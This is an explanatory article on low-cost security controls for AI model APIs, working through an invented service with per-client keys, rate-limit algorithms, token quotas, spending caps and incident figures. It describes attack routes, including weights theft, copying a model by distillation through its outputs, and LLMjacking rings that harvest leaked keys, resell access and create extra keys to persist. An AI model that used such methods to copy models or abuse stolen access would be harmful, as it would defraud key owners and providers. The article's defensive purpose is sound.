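# Low-cost baseline security for AI model APIs: client keys, rate limits, network policies, encryption at rest and audit logs

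## What a model API exposes and what the baseline protects

A model API is a network interface through which clients send prompts to an AI model and receive its answers. A client may be a customer, an application or a team inside the same company, and it never receives the model itself. The model consists of its weights, which are numbers set during training, and anyone who has the weights file can run the model on their own machines. A company that offers a model through an API therefore has to keep that file private while letting customers it doesn't know use the model.

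Five ordinary controls provide part of the protection for a model API: a separate API key for each client, rate limits, network policies, encryption of stored data, and audit logs. None is specific to AI, and web companies used them long before language models. Cloud providers offer them as settings or cheap services, so a small team can have most of them running within days. How much they protect a language model is less obvious, because the answers that honest clients pay for can also be used to copy the model.

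### One request through an invented service

All the worked numbers come from one invented service. It runs a language model with 70 billion parameters, or weights. At 2 bytes per parameter, the model file takes up 140 GB. The model runs in a public cloud on Kubernetes, software that starts and supervises programs across a cluster of machines. The service has 500 clients, who together send 1 million requests a day. An average request has 1,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, about four characters of English.

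That makes roughly 12 requests a second, 2,000 requests a day for the average client and 1.5 billion text tokens a day in total. An average answer is about 2,000 characters, or 2 KB, so a day's answers total about 2 GB. The weights file is as large as 70 days of answers.

The client's program sends a prompt and its API key (a secret string that identifies the client) over an encrypted connection to the gateway, the server in front of the model. The gateway uses the key to identify the client, checks that the client has not used up its allowance, and passes the prompt to a pod in the cluster. A pod is the smallest unit that Kubernetes runs: one or more containers that share a network address. This pod has the weights loaded into the memory of its graphics processors and computes the answer one text token at a time. The answer returns through the gateway, which counts the text tokens, records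 the call and sends the text to the client, while the whole weights file stays in the cluster.

The weights are stored in at least two places: in cloud storage, from which each pod fetches them when it starts, and in the memory of every running pod. The copy in memory is normally unencrypted because the processors need the plain numbers to compute with. API keys also exist in two places, with the client, where the service can't see how carefully they are handled, and in a record that the gateway checks against. Each pod also has its own credential for reading the weights from storage, which an intruder who takes over the pod can use. The keys that encrypt the stored files should be kept separately, usually in a key management service, which holds encryption keys and uses them on behalf of callers who have permission. *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), which the US National Security Agency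 wrote with six other agencies from five countries, gives the reason for this separation, which is that nobody should find the encrypted model and its key in the same place.

There are also two kinds of log. The invocation log records calls to the model, with or without the text. The cloud's audit log records what people and programs did to the infrastructure, such as reading a storage bucket or changing a permission. If the example service kept every prompt and answer in full, it would add about 6 GB of text a day. A thief who stole this text could read whatever clients typed and use it to train a copy of the model. The NSA and its partners list logs, along with weights and outputs, among the sensitive information that an operator should encrypt.

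### Four losses

The most complete loss is theft of the weights file. An attacker who gets into the cloud account, a pod or an engineer's laptop can copy the 140 GB file in about 19 minutes over a connection of one gigabit per second. The owner cannot revoke the stolen copy the way they could a leaked key, and the thief can run the model without the gateway's limits or logs. *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a chapter of the AI security guide that the American nonprofit RAND published in February 2026, lists replication of the model and targeted attacks among the consequences.

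Someone can also copy the model's abilities without touching the file, by sending many prompts, collecting the answers and training another model on the pairs. This technique, called distillation, produces only an approximation, though it may be a good one. RAND's *Model Extraction* rates the difficulty of such attacks as low to moderate where safeguards like access controls or query limits are missing, and the consequences as high. In RAND's example, the attacker collects thousands of pairs, at a fraction of what the original model cost. Ten thousand pairs would be 1% of one day's requests at the example service, or what five average clients send in a day. A 140 GB transfer out of a cluster that normally sends out 2 GB a day ought to stand out, but ten thousand extra requests would not, especially if the copier spreads them over many accounts.

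In the third kind of loss, the attacker wants free use of the model rather than the file or a copy. He uses a stolen API key or cloud credential to run his own prompts or sell access to other people, and the client or the service pays the bill. Security researchers call this LLMjacking. It leaves the model as safe as before, but it uses up money and computing capacity, sometimes quickly, because the service charges for every text token.

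The last is harmful use by a client with valid access, such as a registered, paying client that stays within its limits but asks the model for help with fraud or malware. Authentication works as designed here, but it only helps the operator identify whom to contact afterwards.

Real incidents combine these losses. A thief can use one stolen key for distillation, or sell it to someone who writes malware with it. It still helps to consider the losses separately because they take different routes. An attacker who steals the model file bypasses the API and goes through storage, pods or staff accounts. Copying, use of stolen credentials and harmful use all come through the API as well-formed requests. A control that guards one route may do nothing on the other.

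### What "baseline" means

A control belongs in the baseline if it is standard in the industry, if a company can buy it or switch it on instead of building it, and if it is aimed at common attackers. These attackers search public code for leaked keys, try passwords from old breaches and look for storage left open by mistake, and they move on if they find nothing. A state intelligence service targeting a particular model will keep trying. RAND's separate report on model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels that extend to attackers of that kind.

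RAND uses "baseline" in a similar but wider sense. In *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool*, Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues (2026) offer developers and security staff a catalogue of controls and a questionnaire that selects among them. They divide the life of an AI system into four phases (design, develop, deploy and operate) and give baseline controls for each. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* describes baseline controls as "what every system must have"; further tables adapt and extend them for each phase.

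For the design phase, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends that developers encrypt API keys and keep them in a secret manager. For the operate phase, it adds that each application should have a unique API token (an access credential, not a text token) with the fewest privileges it needs. A customer with three products would therefore hold three credentials.

RAND first recommends segmentation, which means dividing a network so that sensitive machines cannot be reached from the rest of it. Once a model is in operation, it also recommends firewalls and gateways in front of APIs. For models used in a company's own workflows, it recommends restricting which internal services and network resources the model can reach. This matters when a model can call tools, because an attacker who manipulates the model may otherwise reach whatever the model can.

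The baseline for stored data is encryption and access controls. In the deploy-phase table, RAND recommends encrypting model weights in storage and in transit, restricting access to them by role, and keeping them on secure servers, never on local devices. The baseline for operation includes monitoring for unauthorised access and misuse, and regular audits of how people use the model interface. RAND's full list adds tamper-evident logs of all inputs and outputs.

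The guide's baseline tables for the operate phase don't include rate limits. The full list does, defining them as a restriction on the number of requests per source in a given period, and RAND links them there to resource exhaustion and denial of service. That row doesn't list model theft as a threat, although RAND's own account of model extraction says that the absence of API rate limits lets attackers collect the input-output pairs they need. RAND does list unique API tokens as a protection against model stealing. Its two treatments of rate limits may be compatible, since a per-source limit slows each source, but how much that hinders someone copying a model depends on how many sources they can register.

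RAND's baseline also includes many measures outside the five controls that take longer than an afternoon to set up, such as staff training, confidential computing, and guards and biometric locks for companies with their own machine rooms. Confidential computing uses hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory and proves to a remote party which code is running.

RAND's tables list a reason for each control, typically that it helps reduce the likelihood of some attack, but no measured effect. For the phase-by-phase tables, the researchers ranked controls by a weighted sum of the threats each one addresses, using threat lists from two outside bodies. The ranking measures how broadly a control covers those threats, not how many attacks it has stopped, and RAND presents it only as a starting point.

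### Other guidance that asks for the same controls

One of those two bodies is OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit foundation that maintains a top-ten list of risks for applications built on large language models (LLMs). The relevant entry is "unbounded consumption", in which an application allows users to run the model without adequate limits. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* groups service outages, runaway bills and model cloning under this heading, since all of them depend on an attacker being able to run the model as much as they like. The remedies include rate limits and quotas per source, logging with detection of unusual patterns, restrictions on what the model can reach over the network, and access controls on where models are stored. Encryption at rest is not among them, which makes sense because the entry covers the use of a running model.

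OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, unbounded consumption rose from tenth place to sixth, and the advice to set quotas per source remains. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a blog post from a security vendor, reports that the new entry also recommends token limits and spending caps, because one crafted request can cost far more than another and counting requests is no longer enough. According to Invicti, a vote among practitioners carries three quarters of the weight in the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents carries one quarter, so the rank is still mainly expert opinion and deserves some caution.

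The NSA and its partners published their guidance in April 2024 for organisations that run externally developed models on their own premises or in a private cloud, especially in high-threat settings. The example service runs in a public cloud, so it falls slightly outside that audience, but most of the advice still applies. They recommend authentication and authorisation for every exposed API, firewalls that allow only listed traffic, encryption of stored weights, outputs and logs, and logs that cover inputs, outputs and errors and can trigger automatic alerts. They also recommend monitoring for high-frequency or repetitive inputs, which covers the detection part of rate limiting but not the enforcement. Some of their advice goes well beyond the baseline, such as requiring two people to act together to access the weights, or isolating the weights in a separate enclave.

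The three sets of recommendations largely coincide, but this is weaker confirmation than it looks because the bodies draw on one another. RAND takes threats from OWASP's lists (in an older numbering, where model theft had its own entry), and OWASP's 2025 entry cites RAND's report on model weights. Much of AI security also falls largely outside the five controls. RAND's *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities* finds the highest-threat vulnerabilities concentrated in training data, retrieval systems and the context window, which is the text available to a model when it answers. OWASP's list ranks prompt injection first. An API key does not help against this vulnerability, in which text in the input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend.

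The table below shows how the five controls relate to the four losses. Each cell gives the question that the control helps an operator answer, and a dash means the control and the loss have no direct connection.

| Control | Theft of the weights file | Copying through outputs | Use on stolen credentials | Harmful use by a valid client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate API keys: who is calling? | – | Which accounts are collecting answers? | Whose key is in use? | Which client sent this prompt? |
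| Rate limits: how much? | – | How many answers can one account collect? | How much can a thief spend on one key? | How many such requests can one client send? |
| Network policies: from where to where? | Where can a pod send the file? | – | – | – |
| Encryption at rest: who can read the stored file? | Who can read a copy of the weights? | Who can read the logged answers? | Who can read the stored keys? | – |
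| Audit and invocation logs: what happened? | Who read the weights from storage, and when? | Which accounts asked similar things? | When and from where did the key make calls? | What did the client ask for? |

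## A separate API key for each client

The gateway can tell the example service's 500 clients apart only if each sends a different API key. Issuing separate keys takes little more than a database table and rules for creating, storing and deactivating them. Those rules determine how much harm a stolen key can do and for how long.

### The life of a key

The service makes a key by drawing random bytes from the operating system's cryptographic random number generator. A key with *n* bits of entropy is one of 2ⁿ equally likely strings. At 128 bits, an attacker who could test a billion keys a second would need more than 10¹⁹ years on average to find one of 500 valid keys. Many services use 256 bits, which fit into 43 characters. A key computed from the client's number and sign-up date may look just as random, but ten years of dates and 500 clients give only about 1.8 million possibilities. An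 attacker who knew the method and made 12 guesses a second could try them all in under two days.

A fixed prefix before the random part of a key helps scanning software recognise the key if it leaks. *Keys on Doormats* (Demir, Vekaria and colleagues, 2026) searched about 10 million websites for exposed keys and tested the candidates with the companies that appeared to have issued them. Telegram's keys have a distinctive format, and 85% of the candidates worked. The pattern for GitHub's keys, 40 hexadecimal characters, also matches session identifiers and file fingerprints, and only 119 of 1.9 million candidates worked. Keys for different purposes should also have different prefixes. Google's keys for maps and for the Gemini models start with the same characters, according to Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026). Maps keys are meant to appear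 in public web pages, but a leaked Gemini key can cost its owner money. GitHub can't tell the two apart by pattern, so it doesn't block either when a developer publishes it.

The service shows the new key to the client once and then stores only its hash, a fixed-length value that is easy to compute from the key but infeasible to reverse. A thief who copies the table of hashes can't use them to call the model. An ordinary fast hash function such as SHA-256 is enough for a long random key, though passwords need a deliberately slow one because people choose passwords that are easy to guess. A client that loses its key has to ask for a new one, because the service can't recover the old one.

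For each request, the gateway hashes the key it receives and looks for a record with that hash. The record contains the client's name, the key's status and expiry date, and its scope, which is the set of models and operations it allows. A chatbot's key, for instance, might allow only text generation with one model, so a thief couldn't use it to read stored conversations or create further keys. Hashing 12 keys a second is a negligible load for any server.

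An expiry date disables keys that everyone has forgotten. Truffle Security searched a snapshot of 224 million public GitHub repositories and found 543,699 credentials, for services of all kinds, that still worked. A 90-day lifetime would have disabled all of them. The snapshot closed on 7 August 2025 and the tests took place in late July 2026, so every credential had been public for at least 11 months, and half had been public for more than two years.

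Clients dislike expiry dates because a program stops working if nobody replaces its key in time. Services therefore let two keys overlap:

1. The service issues a second key with the same scope while the first still works.
2. The client puts the new key into its programs, one after another.
3. The service checks its log for calls with the old key and tells the client which programs still use it.
4. When those calls have stopped, the service revokes the old key.

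To revoke a key, the service marks its record as invalid so that the gateway rejects calls that use it. This may not take effect immediately, because gateways often keep recently used records in memory to save a lookup. If a gateway keeps them for five minutes, a thief can use the key for up to five minutes after it is revoked. After a known leak, the client has to choose between revoking the old key at once, which causes a short outage, and leaving it valid while it switches its programs to a new key, which lets the thief keep using it.

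### One key for everybody

Suppose the example service had given all 500 clients the same key. Its log would show a million calls a day from one caller. A thief who made 10,000 calls a day would add 1% to this traffic, which looks like ordinary variation. With separate keys, the same thief using an average client's key would raise its traffic from 2,000 calls a day to 12,000, and the operator would know which client to contact.

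Revoking a leaked key is an even bigger problem when clients share it. If each of 500 clients has a 2% chance of leaking its key in a given year, the service should expect ten leaks a year. Separate keys would require ten replacements, while a shared key would require 5,000, because all 500 clients would have to replace it after each leak. Each time, the operator must either cut off every client at once or leave the thief connected until the slowest client has switched. Many operators would probably put off the change, which is the worst outcome because the thief keeps access.

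The same reasoning applies within a single client. If each application has its own credential, as RAND recommends, a leak may take one of the client's products offline for an hour instead of all of them.

### How keys leak

An API key shows only that the caller has the string, not who the caller is. The gateway can't distinguish a thief who has a client's key from the client. A key also doesn't confirm the client's real identity, because someone who registers under a false name receives a valid key too.

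Programs need a key to call a model, so a developer trying one out may paste the key into the code, which exposes it if the code is published. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that a technical employee of the AI company xAI had exposed a key on GitHub that gave access to private models, some apparently made for work with internal data from Elon Musk's companies. GitGuardian, a company that scans code for credentials, counted 1,275,105 credentials for AI services in code published on GitHub in 2025, 81% more than the year before. That total includes credentials for databases and search tools that developers use alongside models, so not all of them would run a model. Such counts also depend on what the scanner looks for and how it handles duplicates. Finding a key doesn't establish that it worked (*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, 2026).

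Researchers who test each key arrive at smaller numbers. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 11,496 working keys for AI providers, including 742 for OpenAI and 26 for Anthropic, in the public datasets on Hugging Face, a site where people share models and training data. Most of the credentials in the datasets had already leaked elsewhere and were picked up when someone copied public code, web pages or chat logs in bulk. Deleting the original leaves those copies in place, so the owner has to revoke the key. Ayrey estimates that thieves could run up at least $920,000 a year in charges on the OpenAI and Anthropic keys, assuming that each account can spend the default limit of $100 a month. He calls this a minimum, but he never used the keys to run a model, and thieves would get nothing from an account with no payment method.

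Demir and colleagues found 181 working OpenAI keys on 256 websites, where any visitor could read them. They had started with 1,037 strings in the right format, and owners had already revoked or replaced the rest. Across all 14 services in the study, though, a working key had been exposed for 12 months on average. Of the keys in JavaScript files, 62% appeared only in the finished bundle that the website sends to browsers, so a company that scans only its source code would miss them.

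Mobile apps have the same problem, because anyone can download and unpack an app. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them automatically for embedded credentials. A client with a mobile app should keep the key on its own server and have the app call that server, which adds the key and forwards the request to the API.

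A careful client can also lose a key through someone else. Google's threat analysts reported in September 2026 that malware now collects AI tools' configuration files from developers' computers, where keys are often stored unencrypted, according to ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約 知財流出の危険性も高まる「LLMジャッキング」の深刻度*. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a group known as TeamPCP stole AI credentials through supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that the victims install. People also put keys into prompts. McDaniel (2026), in *Dragos Canary Study*, reports that the security company Dragos sent nearly 2 million bait prompts to AI providers and found three that intruders had breached. Thieves tried stolen Amazon cloud keys within hours. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells protection against such leaks, but the speed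 is consistent with other investigators' reports.

### Gateways that hold many keys

A gateway that only checks its own clients' keys can store just the hashes. Many companies also run gateways that forward each request to one of several AI providers. Such a gateway needs the company's provider keys in readable form because it has to send one with each request, so an intruder who gets in may gain access to every AI account the company has.

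Google and its incident response firm Mandiant investigated a case of this kind involving LiteLLM, an open-source gateway. According to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, the attacker exploited a flaw (CVE-2026-40217) to turn ordinary access keys into administrator credentials. Separate keys for each user would not have helped, because the attacker could have used any of them. The low-cost precautions are to install updates quickly, keep the administration page off the public internet, and narrow the scope of the gateway's provider keys.

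Attackers also look for model servers that require no key. Techzine reported that researchers at Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions against decoy AI servers in December 2025 and January 2026, or 972 a day. At that rate, attackers would probably soon find an unprotected server.

### The resale of stolen access

According to the security company Sysdig, researchers published the first documented cases of LLMjacking in mid-2024. By late 2026 it had become a trade with specialised roles, which Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes from Mandiant's investigations. Some groups break into companies, while others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, which collect stolen access and resell it. An LLM Mixer is a criminal form of reseller proxy, a service that passes its customers' requests to a model through accounts it controls.

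Intruders most often got in with a stolen cloud credential, according to Help Net Security, such as the key of a service account (an account for a program instead of a person), a GitHub access token or an active login session. One group collected API keys from public GitHub repositories and checked them with requests too small to trigger an alert. Another, which Google tracks as UNC6993, ran a fake sign-up page for a group of AI users and tricked visitors into pasting in data that contained an access token. The token let the group in without the password or the second login factor. In several cases, the intruders switched on cloud AI services that the victim hadn't been using.

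The victims included banks and other financial firms, retailers, technology companies and transport companies on three continents. At some of them, charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached $1 million in total before anyone revoked the access, Infosecurity Magazine reports. In the best-documented case, someone supplying a mixer called Jet Night made over 500,000 calls in less than eight hours, which cost the victim nearly $1 million. That is about $2 a call and more than 1,000 calls a minute. The example service normally handles about 700 calls a minute from all its clients, so a thief calling at this rate would more than double its load and slow down everyone else.

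Two dollars is a lot for one call. Mixers charge between $0.10 and $25 per million text tokens, according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Even at $25 per million, $2 would buy 80,000 tokens, more than fifty times the average request at the example service. The thief or his customers must have sent very long requests, used very expensive models, or both.

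Jet Night sold unlimited use for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. It would have needed more than 16,000 monthly payments to cover that one bill, which supports Google's view that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that other sellers advertise discounts of up to 97% and promise a free replacement if an AI company blocks the account. So resellers plan for the loss of individual keys, but it can still disrupt their service. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers, and Google thinks they probably happened because victims had found the break-ins and revoked their keys.

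These figures come from companies that called in Mandiant, and companies with larger bills were presumably more likely to do so. They indicate how bad an incident can be, but not how often one happens. Google sells cloud services and security, though it has no obvious reason to advertise that cloud customers can lose a million dollars.

Anthropic describes a group of extortionists, suspected affiliates of the ShinyHunters collective, who stole their targets' AI keys from the targets' software vendors. They used one of these keys for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. The key's owner may have done nothing wrong and still have appeared in the logs as the source of the attacks. People notice a million-dollar bill within hours, but a few attackers working with an AI model may use no more tokens than a busy team of programmers, so a spending cap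 set for such a team would not stop them.

### What the cheap improvements remove

A secrets manager is a cloud service that stores keys in encrypted form and releases them to programs that have permission. The client's program fetches the key at start-up instead of keeping it in the code, so code published by accident contains only the key's name. Rotation is also easier, because the client changes one entry instead of finding every copy. Help Net Security's *AI frenzy feeds credential chaos, secrets leak through code, tools, and infrastructure* (2026) explains that replacing a key often means changing code, deployment pipelines and shared settings, which is one reason leaked keys stay valid for years. A secrets manager doesn't help against an intruder who has the program's permissions, and it puts many keys in one place. Clubic's *Abonnements IA à prix cassés pour les clients, factures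 à un million* notes that the intruders in Google's cases searched secrets managers for further access.

With source-address restrictions, the client lists the internet addresses it calls from, and the gateway rejects the key from any other address. Someone who finds the key on GitHub, or buys it, can't use it from their own machine. This is probably the best-value improvement for a client with fixed servers. It doesn't work for laptops whose addresses change. A client that runs in a public cloud has to arrange a fixed outgoing address first, or its list will include addresses that other customers of the cloud can also obtain.

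Leak scanning shortens the time between a key's leak and its revocation. GitHub checks public code for credentials in formats it knows and can block a developer from publishing one. Truffle Security found that this blocking roughly halves the rate at which recognised credentials become public, but that 51.8% of the credentials that still worked had a format GitHub doesn't block by default. GitHub also forwards leaked keys to the issuing companies in its partner programme, but doesn't require them to revoke the keys.

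A service that issues keys should revoke exposed ones automatically, because warnings work slowly. After Demir and colleagues wrote to the owners of exposed credentials they had found, about half of the credentials were gone within two weeks, but the victim in the Jet Night case lost nearly a million dollars in less than eight hours. Automatic revocation can break a client's product in the middle of the night, but the service can avoid false alarms by hashing the reported string and checking whether it matches a valid key. The service also needs a way to receive reports of exposed keys. KeyDrop, a project that searches the web for such keys, can report them automatically to Google, OpenAI and Stripe, while other large issuers make this harder, according to Consumer Reports' *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*.

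Short-lived credentials remove the need for a permanent key. A program running in a cloud or a Kubernetes cluster can get a signed statement of its identity from the platform. It sends this statement to the service's credential issuer, which checks the signature, looks up what the program may do and returns a credential that works for perhaps an hour. The program requests a new one before the old one expires. Nobody has to store a key, and a copy that turns up in a log file or dataset the next day no longer works. The example service would naturally start with its own pods, which need credentials to read the weights from storage. Clients can follow if their platform issues such statements. However, a thief working at the pace of the Jet Night case could still make more than 60,000 calls in an hour, costing about $125,000.

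The table gives rough costs for the example service, assuming it has 20 secrets of its own to protect and an engineer who already knows the company's cloud.

| Measure | Staff time to set up | Running price |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys with hashes, scopes, expiry and overlap | 1 day with existing gateway software, about a week to build | Practically nothing |
| Secrets manager | 1 to 2 days | About $8 a month plus reads |
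| Source-address restrictions | Half a day, then minutes whenever a client moves | Nothing at the gateway |
| Leak scanning with automatic revocation | 1 to 2 days, mostly for the revocation | Free for public code, about $190 a month for ten developers' private code |
| Short-lived credentials for its own pods | 1 to 3 days | Usually nothing |

The prices used here are from 2025, when Amazon charged $0.40 per secret per month and $0.05 per 10,000 reads for its secrets manager, and GitHub charged $19 per developer per month to scan private code. Companies that would rather run their own scanner can use a free one.

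Rotating keys takes more work, mostly for the clients. If each of the 500 clients replaces its key twice a year and each replacement takes an hour, they spend a total of 1,000 hours a year. The service might spend 25 hours a year if one replacement in twenty leads to a half-hour support call. Monthly rotation would multiply both figures by six, so short-lived credentials soon become less work for clients that can use them.

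### When the attacker can create keys

All of these measures work only if the thief is outside the client's own server. If he controls that server, he can read the key from the program's memory or fetch it from the secrets manager with the program's permission. His calls come from an approved address, and when a short-lived credential expires, he requests the next one just as the program would. Replacing the key is pointless until the client has cleaned or rebuilt the machine. Until then, only a spending cap limits the bill.

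An attacker with permission to create keys can keep access after a key is revoked, even if they have also lost access to the compromised machine. UNC6993 tried to generate additional API keys in its victims' cloud projects and quickly ran up more than $100,000 in charges, according to TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage*. Another attacker kept creating and deleting service accounts to get around the limits on each one. Other intruders left themselves extra accounts, one disguised as an internal billing tool, according to Help Net Security. If a victim revokes only the key on the bill, charges may resume the next day under another key or account.

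The victim should therefore first take away the intruder's ability to create keys and accounts, by ending active login sessions and disabling the accounts the intruder used. The next step is to list every key and service account created or changed since the break-in, using the cloud's audit log. The victim should wait until then to revoke the stolen key and all unexplained ones, and to switch off any AI services that nobody in the company had turned on.

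It is easier to prevent an attacker from getting permission to create keys. A program that calls a model never needs to create keys, so its credential should not allow it. The example service could require a fresh login with a second factor before issuing a new key, which would stop someone who has only a stolen session. It could also limit each client to ten keys and email all of the client's administrators about every new one, since the attacker may be reading one administrator's mail.

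## Rate limits, token limits and spending caps

A service can still limit how much a thief uses a valid key. A rate limit restricts the number of requests or text tokens per unit of time, and a spending cap limits how much money is spent.

### Counting requests

The simplest method is the fixed window. For each client, the gateway stores the start time of the current minute and a count of the requests received since then. It refuses requests once the count reaches the limit, and resets the count to zero when the next minute begins. With a limit of 60 a minute, a client can send 60 requests in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next, for a total of 120 in two seconds, without exceeding the limit in either minute. Longer windows have the same weakness. Google resets its daily request quotas for the Gemini models at midnight Pacific time, so a thief who starts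 late in the evening can use two days' allowance in one night.

With a sliding window, the gateway records the time of each request it admits. It discards times more than a minute old and admits a new request if fewer than 60 remain, so no 60-second period contains more than 60 requests. This takes more memory, which matters for a busy website but hardly for a model API. The example service handles about 700 requests a minute, and storing their times at 8 bytes each takes less than 6 KB.

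Services with far more traffic often keep just two counts, for the current minute and the previous one, and assume that the previous minute's requests arrived evenly. Bursts make this estimate wrong. If 60 requests arrived in the last second of the previous minute, the gateway counts only 30 of them half a minute later and admits 30 more, so 90 requests pass in less than a minute.

The API for the Claude models uses a token bucket, according to Anthropic's *Rate limits*. The tokens in this name are permits to send a request and have nothing to do with text tokens. Each client has a bucket that holds at most *b* permits and refills at *r* permits a second. The gateway stores the number of permits at the client's last request and the time of that request. When a new request arrives, the gateway works through these steps:

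1. It multiplies the seconds since the last request by *r* and adds the result to the stored number, up to the maximum *b*.
2. If the bucket now holds at least one permit, it removes one and admits the request.
3. Otherwise it refuses the request, and it can tell the client how long the next permit will take.

This gives a simple upper bound. In any period of *t* seconds, the bucket starts with at most *b* permits and gains at most *rt* more. Each admitted request uses up one permit, and the bucket can't go below zero, so the number of admitted requests is at most

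*b* + *rt*.

With *b* = 60 and *r* = 1 a second, a client can send up to 120 requests in the first minute and 60 + 86,400 = 86,460 in the first day. The bucket size determines the largest burst, but the daily total depends almost entirely on the refill rate. The average client of the example service sends 2,000 requests a day, so a thief with its key could send 43 times as many without being refused. The thief could collect ten thousand answers for distillation in under three hours.

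A second limit, over a longer period, closes most of this gap. If the service also limits the client to 6,000 requests a day, three times the average, the client can still send its bursts, but the thief can send 93% fewer requests than with the bucket alone.

### Counting text tokens

The cost of a request to a language model depends on how much text goes in and comes out. At the example service's average of 1,500 text tokens per request, 60 requests a minute use 90,000 text tokens. If the model accepts prompts of 100,000 text tokens, a client can send 6 million a minute under the same request limit, nearly six times what all 500 clients normally use together. Large providers therefore limit text tokens too. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to models from several companies through Amazon Bedrock. For some of these models, Bedrock has token quotas but no request limit, according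 to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-runtime endpoint*.

Output tokens cost more than input tokens because the model processes a prompt's text tokens together but generates the answer one token at a time. Anthropic sets separate limits for input and output. Amazon Bedrock often counts both toward a single limit and gives output more weight. For some models, one output text token uses 5, 10 or 15 tokens of the client's quota, according to AWS's *How tokens are counted in Amazon Bedrock*.

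When a request arrives, the gateway can count the prompt but doesn't know how long the answer will be. One solution is to reserve the maximum and settle afterwards. Suppose a client of the example service sends 1,000 text tokens and asks for an answer of at most 2,000:

1. The gateway subtracts 3,000 text tokens from the client's allowance, or refuses the request if less than that remains.
2. The model generates its answer and stops after 2,000 text tokens at the latest.
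3. The answer turns out to be 500 text tokens long, so the gateway charges 1,500 and returns the other 1,500 to the allowance.

Reservation prevents a client from starting more work than its allowance covers, but it can block honest clients who don't set a maximum answer length. AWS re:Post's *tpm rpm quota monitoring dashboard for amazon bedrock*, a page on Amazon's support forum, gives the example of a request to a Claude Sonnet model with 1,000 input text tokens. Bedrock reserves 65,000 text tokens, 1,000 for the input and 64,000 for the longest possible answer, although the actual answer uses only 100. A quota of a million text tokens a minute would admit only 15 such requests at once. Clients can avoid this by setting the maximum close to the length they expect.

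Bedrock can also reserve too few tokens, because it applies the extra weight for output only when it settles the request. In one of AWS's examples, a request reserves 5,250 tokens but finally counts as 9,000. Ten such requests, admitted together, would reserve 52,500 tokens and count as 90,000.

Other providers count differently. Anthropic counts output text tokens as the model produces them and ignores the requested maximum. This is easier on clients, but many long answers can start before their tokens count against the limit. According to OpenAI's *Rate limits*, the company estimates a request's text tokens from its character count and counts the larger of this estimate and the requested maximum. A newer Bedrock interface reserves the maximum and also counts output as it appears. If the output quota runs out, the interface stops the answer midway, according to AWS's *Quotas for the bedrock-mantle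 endpoint*. This enforces the limit strictly, but the client has to handle an incomplete answer.

A limit on simultaneous requests restrains the load more directly. The gateway adds one to a count when a request starts and subtracts one when it ends. Suppose the example service's model generates 50 text tokens a second for each request, so an average answer takes ten seconds. The average client then has a request running less than a quarter of the time. A limit of ten simultaneous requests is far more than it needs, and a thief can get at most 500 output text tokens a second, however he divides them into requests. If a gateway crashes before it subtracts a finished request, the count stays too high, and after ten such failures the client can't send anything. Each counted request therefore needs an expiry time slightly longer than the longest possible answer takes.

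### Several gateways, one count

A service usually runs more than one gateway so that it stays online when one fails. If the example service has four and each keeps its own counts, a client with a limit of 60 requests a minute can make 240 by spreading them across all four. Giving each gateway a quarter of the limit doesn't work well either, because a client whose connections all arrive at one gateway would be limited to 15.

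The usual solution is to keep the counts in a small in-memory database that all the gateways share. The database must read, check and update a count as one indivisible operation. Otherwise, under a limit of 60 requests, two gateways can both read 59 and both admit a request. The database should also supply the time, since the gateways' clocks may differ slightly. The lookup takes around a millisecond, which is negligible for an answer that takes ten seconds.

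The operator has to decide in advance what happens if the store fails. Refusing every request would take the whole service offline, while admitting every request would remove the limits and give an attacker a reason to overload the store. As a compromise, each gateway can fall back on its own counts. With four gateways, a client could then get at most four times its normal limit, which most services can survive for an hour. The gateways could still refuse requests from accounts less than a month old, which have the shortest record of honest use. The failure should also trigger an alarm, because users won't complain about a limiter that admits everything, and it may go unnoticed for weeks.

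### What the large providers publish

The table shows what three providers limit, to whom the limits apply, and how much a client can spend per month. The spending caps rise with the client's tier, which depends mainly on how much the client has paid so far.

| Provider | Limits apply to | Rate limits count | Monthly spending ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Organisation, with optional lower limits for each workspace | Requests, input text tokens and output text tokens per minute | $500, $1,000 or $200,000; none for clients with custom terms |
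| OpenAI | Organisation and project | Requests and text tokens, per minute or per day | $100 to $200,000 |
| Google | Project | Requests per minute and per day, input text tokens per minute, and for some accounts money per ten minutes | $250 to $100,000 or more for the whole billing account |

None of the three applies its standard limits to a single API key, so a thief who creates more keys in the same project gains no extra capacity. But a thief with one leaked key can use up the allowance of the whole project or organisation, and then all the client's products that share it stop working. Clients can reduce this risk by putting each product in its own project or workspace with a lower limit. Amazon assigns Bedrock quotas to each cloud account and may change them after late payment or fraud, according to AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock*.

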